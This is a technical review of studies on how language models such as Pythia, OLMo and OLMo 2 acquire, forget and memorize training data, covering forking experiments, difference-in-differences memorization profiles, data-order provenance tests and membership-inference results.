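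These experiments targeted questions that the model got wrong at that checkpoint, so the replays score below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Any disturbance that changed the model's answers at random would move its score up towards 25%. A rise to 22.7% is therefore no evidence of learning, while a rise to 59.4% is strong evidence. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the 7B model gained more because larger models are easier to improve. That is possible, but the two sizes also differed in target questions and fork length.

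### Invented facts at three stages of training

Researchers can't be sure which real facts a model had already learned before the branch point. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* by inventing facts. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars under a statesman called Zorgon. They then forked the first-generation OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training.

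The forks restored the optimizer state and the learning-rate schedule. Each passage went at the front of an ordinary training sequence, which lost the same number of tokens from its end. There were three schedules, with 40 passages each:

- Duplication: the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart.
- Paraphrase: ten exposures at the same interval, with different wording each time.
- Once: a single exposure at the start.

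After 1,000 steps, the models trained for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text, so that Chang and colleagues could measure forgetting.

Each passage had five incomplete sentences for each of three depths of learning. Memorization sentences came word for word from the passage, and semantic sentences paraphrased them. Compositional sentences required the model to combine information from several parts of the passage. The score was the log-probability the model assigned to the phrase missing from the end of each sentence.

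#### Small gains and steady forgetting

The log-probability jumped soon after each exposure and then fell until the next one. The gains were largest for memorization and smallest for compositional sentences. With ten exposures, the gains added up, because each jump started from what remained of the earlier ones. Chang and colleagues concluded that a model learns facts by accumulating many small gains, each partly lost to forgetting.

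To measure forgetting, they compared the gain that remained after $t$ steps with the gain at its peak:

$$R(t)=\frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t}-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of the missing phrase, and the peak is its highest value in the 50 steps after the last exposure. The window is 50 steps long because Adam's running average spreads the effect of a batch over several updates. If a phrase's log-probability starts at −8, peaks at −5 and has dropped to −6.5 after 1,000 steps, then $R$ is 0.5, meaning the model has kept half of what it gained.

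When Chang and colleagues plotted $R$ against the logarithm of the number of steps, the points lay close to a straight line. The slope of this line, called the decay constant, is the share of the gain that the model loses each time the number of steps grows tenfold. With a decay constant of 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the gain between 10 and 100 steps, and another quarter between 100 and 1,000. They call this a power law, though a straight line on this plot means the decay is logarithmic.

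| Sentences, 7B model | Schedule | 170B tokens | 500B tokens | 1.5T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Duplication | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Memorization | Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Semantic | Duplication | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Semantic | Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Compositional | Duplication | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Compositional | Paraphrase | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

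The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model, but a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from an exposure than one trained on 170 billion. With duplicated passages, forgetting was somewhat slower at the last checkpoint, but the learning rate there was only 0.0001, compared with 0.00028 at the first. Chang and colleagues repeated the test with the same constant learning rate at all three checkpoints. Forgetting was then no longer slower overall at the last checkpoint, and the gain from each exposure was still no larger.

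#### Duplication and paraphrase

Repeating the same passage produced larger jumps than rewording it at all three depths, but the model also tended to forget repeated passages faster. By step 2,000, the two schedules had reached similar levels. With rewording, the gap between memorization and semantic sentences almost disappeared. Chang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why removing duplicates from training data improves models.

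The evidence on forgetting is weaker than that suggestion implies. In the table, the decay constant is lower for paraphrased passages than for repeated ones in seven of the nine comparisons. In the test with a constant learning rate, it is lower in only three and higher in five. That test also used a smaller batch size, so it isn't clear which change removed the advantage. The 1B model at 500 billion tokens forgot the paraphrased passages at least as fast as the repeated ones.

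The two schedules also used different passages. Some invented facts are easier to remember than others, and with 40 passages per schedule, a difference of 0.02 or 0.04 could come from the choice of passages. Rotating the passages through the schedules in separate forks would remove this problem.

#### How often does a model need to see a fact?

If the model loses a fixed share of its gain with each tenfold increase in steps, the gain eventually disappears. For duplicated passages at the 500-billion-token checkpoint of the 7B model, the line for memorization reaches zero after about 105 billion further tokens. Chang and colleagues use this to suggest a "learnability threshold" for how often a fact must appear. If a fact appears less often, each gain fades before the next exposure, and the model never learns it, however long it trains. This could be why models are poor at obscure facts.

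The idea is plausible, but the researchers measured forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, and extrapolated the trend more than 15 times further. They note that the real threshold may differ from their estimate and probably depends on the kind of fact.

They also found that smaller batches lead to faster forgetting. With 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048, the line reached zero after about 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. Most of this 37-fold difference arises because the smaller batches have one-sixteenth as many tokens per step. Measured in steps, the line reached zero after about 11,000 instead of 25,000. The small-batch forks also started with a fresh optimizer state, and each invented passage made up a larger share of its batch.

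#### How well does the design isolate the cause?

These injections changed far less of the training text than the document swaps in OLMo 2. The passages replaced only small parts of the batches, so a change in topic mix or word frequency is unlikely to explain jumps that follow the injections so closely. The experiment is therefore the clearest demonstration so far that a model can learn something about a fact from a single exposure and then lose much of what it learned.

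Another limitation is that all the passages came from GPT-4 and have a similar style, so part of each gain may come from the model getting used to that style. Testing on passages that never appeared in training would have shown how large this part was. Chang and colleagues also do not report repeating the forks with the same settings. For at least the last 1,500 steps, the ordinary text came from step 360,000 of OLMo's training onwards. That ensured the text was new at every checkpoint, but the two earlier checkpoints would have trained on different text next. The forks therefore show how a model at each stage responds to new facts, but do not reconstruct OLMo's own history.

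### Do models become harder to teach?

Later work has supported the general picture of accumulation and forgetting. The models that Sobotka and colleagues trained on invented creatures also lost, within a few hundred steps, much of what they had learned. In the ParaRel results, removing the most recent exposures to a fact lowered accuracy but not to the baseline, as expected if a model builds up a fact over many exposures.

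The evidence is less clear for the claim that later checkpoints learn just as well. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, used an expanded set of the same invented passages and found that OLMo models became worse at learning new facts as pretraining went on. The models also became more likely to lose existing knowledge, as measured by six ordinary benchmarks.

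Their explanation concerns the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. One common view is that such a layer works like a memory. It holds many stored vectors and, for each token, adds them together with different weights, called coefficients. Kim and colleagues averaged the size of each coefficient over a sample of text that all the checkpoints had already trained on. If $\bar c_i$ is the average for vector $i$, then its share of the total is $p_i=\bar c_i/\sum_k \bar c_k$, and the entropy of the layer is

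$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

A model's knowledge entropy is the sum of the entropies of its layers. A layer with four vectors that it uses equally has an entropy of 1.39, using natural logarithms. If one vector has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A low value therefore means the model relies on a few of its stored vectors.

Knowledge entropy fell steadily during pretraining in both the 1B and 7B models, most of all in the last layer. Kim and colleagues think this decline makes learning harder because new facts have to overwrite the same few active vectors, which already store other information.

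The correlation alone is weak evidence, since many things change steadily during pretraining and any of them would correlate with a decline in learning. Kim and colleagues therefore took a late checkpoint and increased the activity of its unused vectors. The altered model learned more new facts and forgot less, which is better evidence that the narrow use of vectors is part of the cause. It still did worse than an earlier checkpoint with the same knowledge entropy, so something else must contribute.

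The disagreement with Chang and colleagues may partly arise because the two groups measured different things. Chang and colleagues measured the jump right after an exposure, while Kim and colleagues measured what the model knew at the end of a whole period of training. A late checkpoint could gain as much from each exposure as an early one and still finish with less if it forgets faster. There is a hint of this in the constant-learning-rate test by Chang and colleagues, where the decay constant rose from 0.29 at the first checkpoint to 0.35 at the last for memorizing duplicated passages, but fell for compositional sentences.

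The experiments also differed in their training conditions. Kim and colleagues mainly continued training on medical abstracts, with batches of 128 sequences and a learning rate of 0.0004. That is four times the rate at which Chang and colleagues restarted the 7B model at 1.5 trillion tokens, so it is a much bigger jump for a late checkpoint than for an early one. Kim and colleagues also tried other settings, including a rate of 0.0001 and batches of 2,048. But their main experiment is closer to teaching a partly trained model a new subject than to a fork that changes a few documents and keeps the original schedule. For teaching a new subject, they recommend starting from a checkpoint about halfway through pretraining, which still learns new facts well and already has good general abilities.

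## How can a known data order measure memorization without retraining?

A finished training run already contains millions of comparisons like the one between a treated run and a control run. EleutherAI shuffled its data before training, so it was random whether Pythia reached a given passage at step 5,000 or step 80,000. At the step-50,000 checkpoint, the model has trained on some passages and not yet on others, and nothing about the passages explains the difference. Social scientists call this a natural experiment because the treatment is assigned by chance, as in a randomized trial, although nobody set out to run one.

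With enough passages, we can use how well the model predicts those it hasn't trained on to estimate roughly how well it would have predicted the others without training on them. Lesci and colleagues used this estimate to measure memorization in Pythia. They only had to run the published checkpoints on a sample of text.

### What the method estimates

Let $x$ be a text, such as one packed sequence from Pythia's training data, and let $Y_c(x)$ be its log-likelihood at checkpoint $c$. The run used $x$ at step $G(x)$. To describe what would have happened otherwise, statisticians use potential outcomes. Here, $Y_c(x;g)$ is the score that $x$ would have at checkpoint $c$ if the run had used it at step $g$, and $Y_c(x;\infty)$ is its score if the run had never used it. For a text used at step $g$, the effect of training on it is

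$$\tau_{x,c}=Y_c(x;g)-Y_c(x;\infty).$$

A text's counterfactual memorization is how much training on the text changes the probability the model assigns to it, even if the model cannot recite any of it.

Anyone can observe $Y_c(x;g)$ by running the checkpoint, but $Y_c(x;\infty)$ is unobservable because the run did use $x$. Lesci and colleagues therefore average over all the texts used at the same step:

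$$\tau_{g,c}=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_c(x;g)-Y_c(x;\infty)\mid G(x)=g\big].$$

The missing quantity is now a group's average, and the average for a similar group of unused texts can replace it. The values of $\tau_{g,c}$ for every step $g$ and checkpoint $c$ form a grid, which Lesci and colleagues call the model's memorization profile. Entries where $c$ comes before $g$ are zero, because the model had not yet trained on those texts.

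### Two estimators

The simplest estimate compares the average score of the trained texts, $\bar Y_c(g)$, with the average score of held-out texts at the same checkpoint:

$$\hat\tau^{\text{diff}}_{g,c}=\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_c(\infty).$$

This difference estimator is unbiased if both groups are random samples from the same pool of text. That is not quite true for the Pythia models in this study, because EleutherAI removed near-duplicates from the training data but not from the validation set, which supplies the held-out texts. Repeated boilerplate is easy to predict, so the held-out texts could score higher or lower than the training texts for reasons unrelated to memorization.

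The difference-in-differences estimator removes any constant gap of this kind. It subtracts each group's score at the last checkpoint before the run used the trained texts:

$$\hat\tau^{\text{did}}_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big).$$

It relies on two assumptions:

- Parallel trends: if the run had not used the texts from step $g$, their average score would have changed by the same amount as the held-out average.
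- No anticipation: training on a text has no effect before it happens.

These assumptions are enough because the unobservable average is the sum of a starting value and a later change. No anticipation means the starting value is the trained group's observed score at $g-1$. Parallel trends means the later change equals the change in the held-out texts' score. Adding the two gives the score the trained group would have had without training, and subtracting that from its actual score gives the formula above.

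Difference-in-differences is also less noisy. Suppose all scores have variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between a text's scores at the two checkpoints is $\rho$. With $n_g$ trained and $n_\infty$ held-out texts, the variances are

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{n_g}+\frac{1}{n_\infty}\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{n_g}+\frac{1}{n_\infty}\Big)$$

for the difference and difference-in-differences estimators, respectively. The second is smaller whenever $\rho$ is above 0.5. That is almost certain here, because a text that is hard to predict at one checkpoint is usually hard at the next. If $\rho$ is 0.99, the standard error falls to about a seventh.

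### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model trained on a group of texts between steps 80,000 and 81,000. The table gives invented average log-likelihoods in nats per token.

| Texts | Step 80,000 | Step 81,000 | Step 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on | −2.400 | −2.380 | −2.381 |
| Held out | −2.450 | −2.448 | −2.436 |

At step 81,000, the difference estimator gives −2.380 − (−2.448) = 0.068. But the trained texts already scored 0.050 higher before the model was trained on them. Difference-in-differences gives 0.020 − 0.002 = 0.018 nats per token, or about 37 nats over a 2,048-token sequence.

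By step 90,000, the estimate has fallen to 0.019 − 0.014 = 0.005, so nearly three-quarters of the effect has gone. The held-out texts have kept improving over the same period, and this general improvement has hidden the forgetting in the trained texts, which have lost only 0.001.

### The memorization profiles of Pythia

Lesci and colleagues studied the deduplicated models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. They left out the 2.8-billion model because of the possible mismatch with its data order. The 1-billion model is also missing from their list, and they don't give a reason.

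They drew ten batches at random from each group of 1,000 batches between two checkpoints, and ten sequences from each batch drawn. The full run has 143 groups, which gave them 14,300 training sequences, and they added 2,000 sequences from the Pile's validation set. Their main analysis stops near the end of the first pass through the data, so it covers 95 of the groups and 96 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 95,000.

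Scoring all 16,300 sequences at 96 checkpoints means processing about 3.2 billion tokens. Predicting a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the measurement uses less than 0.4% of the compute used to train the model. Lesci and colleagues ran it on a server with a single A100 processor.

The results cover three points in time. "Instantaneous" memorization is the effect at the first checkpoint after the model trained on a group. It was stronger in larger models. It was also stronger early in training than late, roughly following the learning rate.

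Persistent memorization is memorization that remains at later checkpoints. It was stronger in larger models, and the 70-million-parameter model showed none. On average, the effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model had trained on the text.

Residual memorization is the effect at step 95,000. For many groups it was no longer distinguishable from zero, and it was strongest for the groups used last in training.

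Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both the strong early effects and the recency effect. Larger updates store more of a new text in the weights but also overwrite more of the older texts. This is plausible, but the learning rate falls as the model matures, so profiles from a single run can't separate the effects of learning rate and maturity. Studies cited in *Position* found that models absorb text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, which would suggest that maturity matters too. The learning rate isn't needed to explain the recency effect either, since the model had the least time to forget the last groups. At step 95,000, the learning rate was still about a third of its peak, so the residual estimates do not describe the finished models.

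The levelling-off is harder to interpret because the average at each delay includes a different set of groups. Seventy groups contribute at 25,000 steps after exposure, but only the 15 earliest contribute at 80,000 steps, and they trained at a higher learning rate. If the plateau is real, it suggests that forgetting slows down more than the forks with invented facts by Chang, Park and colleagues implied. In those forks, the extrapolated forgetting line reached zero after about 105 billion tokens, or some 50,000 Pythia steps. Following the same texts throughout would be a cleaner test, and a randomized experiment on OLMo 2 later did this for single exposures.

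The profiles had similar shapes across model sizes, and the 410-million-parameter model's profile predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's well. The two smallest models' profiles were less useful, perhaps because of known instabilities in their training. A study of exact recitation shows that predicting which particular sequences a large model will memorize is much harder than predicting the general pattern of memorization.

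### Why an earlier study found no effect of order

The original Pythia paper came to a different conclusion about the same models. Biderman and colleagues expected later text to be memorized more because the model would have less time to blend it with everything else. They prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly when it always chose the most probable token.

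They then went through the sequences in training order and counted the memorized ones in each batch of 512. If memorized sequences turn up at a constant rate, averaging $\lambda$ per batch, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

For the 12-billion-parameter model, a quantile–quantile plot comparing the observed counts with those the distribution predicts showed an extremely good fit on both versions of the data. Biderman and colleagues concluded that data order has little effect on memorization, and that developers can't protect sensitive text by moving it to the beginning or end of training.

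Lesci and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from the choice of measure and statistical method, and both probably matter.

#### The measure

An exact-match test counts a text only if all 32 tokens are right, so it misses almost every change in probability. Similarly, when Lesci and colleagues replaced log-likelihood with a coarser measure, the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, they mostly missed the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model.

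The texts that pass an exact-match test are also unusual. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found most verbatim memorization in Pythia involves heavily duplicated text. If a software licence appears a thousand times, its copies are spread across the whole run, and the position of any one copy hardly matters. Deduplication reduces this problem, but the deduplicated models train on about half of their documents a second time in a new order, which also makes the effect of the first pass harder to isolate.

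Some texts may pass a memorization test because they are easy to predict. Eichin and colleagues compared sequences that the finished 1-billion-parameter model could complete with sequences that it couldn't. Among texts with at most five copies in the training data, the model's loss already differed between the two groups by step 1,000. If five copies are scattered at random over 143,000 steps, the chance that any of them has appeared by then is less than 4%. Most of this early gap therefore can't come from training on those texts. The texts that the model could later complete either resemble other text in the data or are more predictable.

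Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, found another sign that recitation depends on more than one exposure. Among the first 23 million training sequences, they identified those that the finished 12-billion-parameter model could complete. A checkpoint from about step 23,000 had already trained on all of these sequences but could complete only half of them. The model learned to recite the other half later, because it saw more copies or because it had improved in general. The finished model also failed to complete 8% of the sequences that the early checkpoint could complete.

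The exact-match test is also fragile, because a single wrong token makes a sequence fail. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the memorized sequences they sampled from the published lists, although only a small fraction of the tokens differed. They attributed the differences to small numerical variations in hardware and software.

#### The statistics

A good Poisson fit does not rule out a gradual trend. Suppose the rate of memorized sequences rises steadily from four per batch at the start of training to six at the end, so late text is 50% more likely to be memorized. The mean count is five, and a Poisson distribution with that mean has a variance of five. The trend adds only $(6-4)^2/12\approx0.33$ to the variance, which raises the standard deviation from 2.24 to 2.31. That difference is very hard to see on a quantile–quantile plot. With about 286,000 batches, a formal test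 would detect it easily, and the trend would also be easy to see in a plot of the counts against the training step.

The two findings may therefore be compatible, because the rate of exact recitation could be nearly constant while text seen later in training still gets slightly higher probabilities. But the broader claim that order has little influence on memorization does not hold up, and *Position*, whose first author also led the Pythia paper, accepts this.

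Biderman and colleagues recommended placing sensitive text early in training so that developers could notice memorization before the run finished. Lesci and colleagues give the same advice, but their reason is that the model will then forget more of the text.

### How far the design can be trusted

The estimates apply to groups of texts. For a single text, the same calculation would subtract the average change in the held-out texts from that text's change, but the text may have a trend of its own. If the model is improving at legal language, it will improve more than average on a contract, even one it hasn't trained on. Averaging over many texts evens out these differences. A copyright holder who wants to know about one book therefore needs a different method.

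The model has time to forget during the 1,000 steps between checkpoints, so the measured effect is smaller than the immediate one. The forks with invented facts allow a rough estimate of this loss. If a model loses a fifth of its gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold, texts spread evenly over the 1,000 steps will have lost about half of their gain by the checkpoint, on average. The effect right after exposure could then be about twice the reported one. Saving more checkpoints during a replay would show how large the difference is.

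Relations between texts are a more serious problem. In Pythia's shuffled order, the parts of one book can be thousands of steps apart. Training on chapter 3 will probably help the model predict chapter 7, at least through shared names and style. The training sequences benefit from this throughout the run, but the held-out sequences don't, because no part of their documents is in the training data. The two groups' trends may therefore not be parallel. Some of what looks like persistent memorization of one sequence could come from later training on other parts of the same document.

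Training sequences that the run has not yet reached would make a fairer comparison group, because they also have related sequences in the data. They can be used only until the run trains on them, so few would remain for comparisons at long delays. They could also be used to check the original design's parallel-trends assumption. If it holds, sequences scheduled for step 90,000 should improve no faster than the validation texts before that step.

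Related texts can also make the estimates too small. If an inexact copy of a passage appeared earlier in the run, the model has already learned some of the passage, so the later exposure adds less. If training on a passage also improves predictions on similar held-out texts, the estimator subtracts that improvement as part of the general trend. The estimator measures how much more the model improves on the texts it trained on than on comparable texts it didn't.

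### Other ways to measure memorization

Other methods differ mainly in how they fill in the missing score, $Y_c(x;\infty)$.

An extraction test, such as the 32-token test above, sets it to zero by assuming that the model could not have recited the text without training on it. That assumption is reasonable for a long string of random characters, but not for a list of weekdays or a standard copyright notice. *Position* notes that when a model appears to have memorized a text after a single exposure, it has often reconstructed a template or a common pattern. Extraction tests are still the most direct evidence for some legal and privacy questions, which depend on whether a model will output a text at all.

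Influence functions estimate how the final weights would change if one text were missing. With $N$ training texts, final weights $\theta_T$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, the approximation is

$$\theta_{-x}\approx\theta_T+\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_T,x).$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ gives the direction in which the text was pulling the weights, and the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Running the model with the weights $\theta_{-x}$ then gives an estimate of the missing score. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum and training has reached it. Language models meet neither condition, and an intermediate checkpoint is even further from meeting the second.

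Researchers can also train many models, some with the text and some without, and compare the averages. This estimates memorization of each text with few assumptions, but takes an enormous amount of compute for a large model. Because it averages over initial weights and data orders, it measures how much this kind of model tends to memorize the text, whereas Lesci and colleagues wanted to measure memorization in one particular run. According to *Position*, researchers often confuse the two.

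*Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to study averages over many orders with less compute. The method keeps one batch at a fixed position, shuffles all the others, and uses saved checkpoints to estimate the final model for each shuffle without training it. Repeating this with the batch at another position shows how much its position matters on average, provided the estimated models are accurate.

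Eichin and colleagues simulate a single training step. They take a released checkpoint, put the text into a batch, and calculate how much of the resulting change in loss comes from the text and how much comes from the rest of the batch. They can do this for each text at every checkpoint, wherever the text appeared in the run. Memorized texts with many copies moved the weights most strongly towards fitting those texts, but updates from other data tended to undo this. Other data counteracted memorized texts with few copies much less, which may be why a few exposures were enough. The study used only 32 sequences in each category, and Eichin and colleagues had to estimate part of the optimizer state.

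| Method | Source of the missing score | Single texts | What the result describes | New training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Held-out texts | No | One run, at any checkpoint | None |
| Extraction test | Assumed to be zero | Yes | One model | None |
| Influence functions | Calculated from the final weights | Yes | One fully trained model | None |
| Averaging retrained models | Models trained without the text | Yes | A type of model and its training method | Many full runs |
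| Fork | A control run without the text | If the effect exceeds the noise | One run from the branch point onwards | Short runs |

### Testing whether one model derives from another

If a model remembers later training text slightly better, its predictions faintly reflect the order of its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, by Rohith Kuditipudi, Jing Huang and colleagues, uses this effect to test whether someone has built a product on another developer's model. A palimpsest is a parchment on which earlier writing still shows through. The same test revealed the probable labelling mistake in Pythia 2.8B.

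The developer samples training texts, records the step at which the run used each one, and obtains the suspect model's log-likelihood for each. The test statistic is the Spearman correlation between the steps and the log-likelihoods, which compares their rankings. A positive value means the suspect model tends to assign higher probability to texts used later in the run.

#### Why a random order gives exact p-values

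Suppose a developer trained a model on four texts in a random order, and the suspect model's log-likelihoods for those texts rise in exactly that order. Four texts have 24 possible orders. If the suspect model has no connection with the training run, each order was equally likely to be the one the developer used, so the probability of a perfect match is 1 in 24.

This calculation needs no assumptions about the texts or the suspect model, because the probability comes entirely from the developer's shuffle. It holds even if some texts are far easier than others, or if the suspect model trained on the same four texts in its own order.

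With thousands of texts there are too many orders to list, so the developer can reshuffle the step labels at random $m$ times and recompute the statistic each time. If $b$ of the shuffles score at least as high as the real order, then

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

If there is no connection, the real order is one of $m+1$ interchangeable orders and is equally likely to have any rank among them. A p-value of 0.01 or less therefore occurs at most 1% of the time.

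With 999 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.001. To get smaller values, Kuditipudi and colleagues use a standard formula for the distribution of the Spearman correlation. The formula is very accurate for large samples, but the exact size of a p-value like $10^{-60}$ means little.

The guarantee depends on the shuffle being random. If a developer puts web pages first and textbooks last, a model that is good at textbooks will show a correlation with that order, whatever the model's origin. When training has several stages, the test has to use data from a single stage.

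#### How well it works

The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. A correlation of 0.01 is about ten standard errors from zero with a million sequences, but too small to distinguish from noise with a thousand.

A reference model helps the test account for how hard each text is in general, because the test can use the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. For the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 20 million tokens gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference model and $8\times10^{-20}$ with the standard 6.9-billion-parameter model as the reference. The reference model has to be independent of the data order being tested, so another deduplicated Pythia model would be a bad choice because it shares that order.

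Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo. The p-value was around $10^{-8}$ or lower for all but six. The weakest results came from 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models. Three of these had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning had probably erased much of what they had learned. A high p-value therefore doesn't prove that a model is independent. Models with no connection to the Pythia orders gave no significant results.

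At step 140,000 of deduplicated Pythia's training, the test still detected the order of texts from the first 70,000 steps, with a p-value of about $2\times10^{-66}$. By step 95,000, Lesci and colleagues could no longer detect an effect for many of their groups, but each of those groups had only 100 sequences. The test pools tens of thousands of short texts, which reveals differences far too small to detect in one such group.

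If the developer can see only text written by the suspect model, the most sensitive version of the test is to repeat the last part of training several times with the data reshuffled, then check whether the original model gives the text a higher probability than these forks do. In experiments with very small models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to identify a model from 320 tokens of its writing. The test stopped working after the model was fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

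## What did a randomized rerun of OLMo 2's mid-training find?

Banaei and colleagues found that a single exposure to a document during mid-training raises the probability the model assigns to a typical token in it by about 2%. About a dozen documents, with suitable texts for comparison, are enough to show that the model trained on the collection they came from, but one document rarely is. They forked OLMo 2 1B and reran the whole 50-billion-token stage, using AI2's released seed-42 run as the control. A coin flip decided which documents the model trained on, so the estimate doesn't depend on how comparable the held-out texts were, as the Pythia estimates did.

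### Matched pairs and coin flips

The documents came mainly from arXiv (scientific papers), Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Within each source, Banaei and colleagues grouped documents of similar length, sorted them by how well the starting checkpoint predicted them, and paired neighbours in the list. This gave 7,814 pairs. For each pair, a coin flip determined which document to insert and which to hold out. Another 7,053 documents from the same sources stayed out of the treated run as a background group.

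The main results use 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and was new to the model. To check that it was new, the researchers searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training text for overlaps of at least 40 words and removed 156 candidates. The search could have missed paraphrases and shorter overlaps. The researchers used the remaining pairs for other purposes, such as inserting a paper up to 32 times or inserting an edited Wikipedia page whose original the model had already seen.

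Let $L_{\text{treat}}(d)$ and $L_{\text{ctrl}}(d)$ be the average log-likelihood per token of document $d$ under the two models. The document's gain is

$$\tau(d)=L_{\text{treat}}(d)-L_{\text{ctrl}}(d),$$

and the estimated effect of inclusion is the average difference in gain within the $N$ pairs:

$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tau(d_{i,\text{in}})-\tau(d_{i,\text{out}})\big].$$

Each inserted paper needs a held-out partner as well as the control run, because the treated model also improved on documents it never trained on. It improved by 0.0421 nats per token on held-out arXiv papers and by about 0.065 on papers inserted once, a difference of 0.0232. Comparing the treated and control models on the inserted papers only would attribute all 0.065 to training on those papers, nearly three times the right amount. Subtracting the held-out partner's gain removes the improvement common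 to both papers.

The coin flips also provide a significance test. If inclusion had no effect, swapping the two documents in a pair would only reverse the sign of their difference, so either sign would be equally likely. The researchers randomly reassigned the signs of the differences 100,000 times and compared the resulting averages with the actual average.

### The effect of one exposure

The average effect was 0.0221 nats per token, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0212 to 0.0229. None of the 100,000 random sign patterns gave an average that large. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner.

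The standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, which is larger than the average effect. Dividing the average effect by this standard deviation gives a standardized effect, Cohen's $d_z$, of 0.71. An effect of this size is easy to detect across thousands of pairs, but it leaves plenty of overlap between documents the model trained on and documents it didn't.

#### Can it identify a single document?

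Membership inference is the task of working out from a model's outputs whether a document was in its training data. Banaei and colleagues used the gain $\tau(d)$ as the score, and called documents the treated model had trained on members. They report several measures of how well the score works:

- The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. The result was 0.767. This is lower than the 85.4% for matched pairs because a random comparison can set a Wikipedia page against an arXiv paper.
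- The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of members above a threshold that only 1% of non-members exceed. The result was 3.8%. In the experiment, that meant finding 186 of the 4,832 members while wrongly flagging 48 non-members.
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are members, so it depends on how common members are. If half of the documents are members, the precision is 79%. If only 0.2% are, 100,000 documents contain 200 members. The test finds about eight of them and wrongly flags nearly 1,000 other documents, so the precision is below 1%.

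The other two measures show why an AUC of 0.767 isn't useful for deciding whether a company trained on a particular book, at least after a single exposure.

The results vary widely by document type. The last column below uses a separate threshold for each type, and setting that threshold requires non-members of the same type.

| Documents, inserted once | Pairs | Effect (nats per token) | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
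|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange posts | 1,000 | 0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Wikipedia pages absent from the training snapshot | 600 | 0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| Wikipedia pages created after the data cutoff | 1,000 | 0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
| Full arXiv papers | 1,982 | 0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% |
| Beginnings of arXiv papers | 250 | 0.0264 | 0.713 | 2.8% |

The average effect is similar in every row, so it cannot explain why StackExchange posts are so much easier to identify. How much the scores of non-members vary does differ between rows. For long papers, scoring the text beyond the first 4,096 tokens raised the AUC by only 0.003, from 0.726 to 0.729.

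The researchers also computed a standardized score by dividing each document's gain by an estimate of its noise, based on how much the gain varied from token to token. With one threshold for all documents, this raised the share of members detected from 3.8% to 8.8%. With a separate threshold for each document type, the overall share rose from 16.5% to 31.4%. These thresholds are imprecise, because 1% of 1,000 non-members is only ten documents and 1% of 250 is about two.

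#### Can it identify a collection?

Averaging over documents reduces the noise. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of matched pairs needed is about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{d_z}\right)^2=\left(\frac{2.487}{0.71}\right)^2\approx 12.3,$$

so 13 pairs are enough. Banaei and colleagues checked this by drawing 13 pairs at random many times, and the test detected the effect in 81% of the draws.

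An author with 13 articles may still be unable to prove that a model trained on them, because the test requires a comparable non-member for each article and a very similar model that did not train on them. An outsider is unlikely to have such a model, so the researchers also tried weaker references.

| Reference model | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
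| Same-seed control | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| AI2's run with seed 42069 | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None, using average log-likelihood | 0.519 | 1.4% | Not reported |

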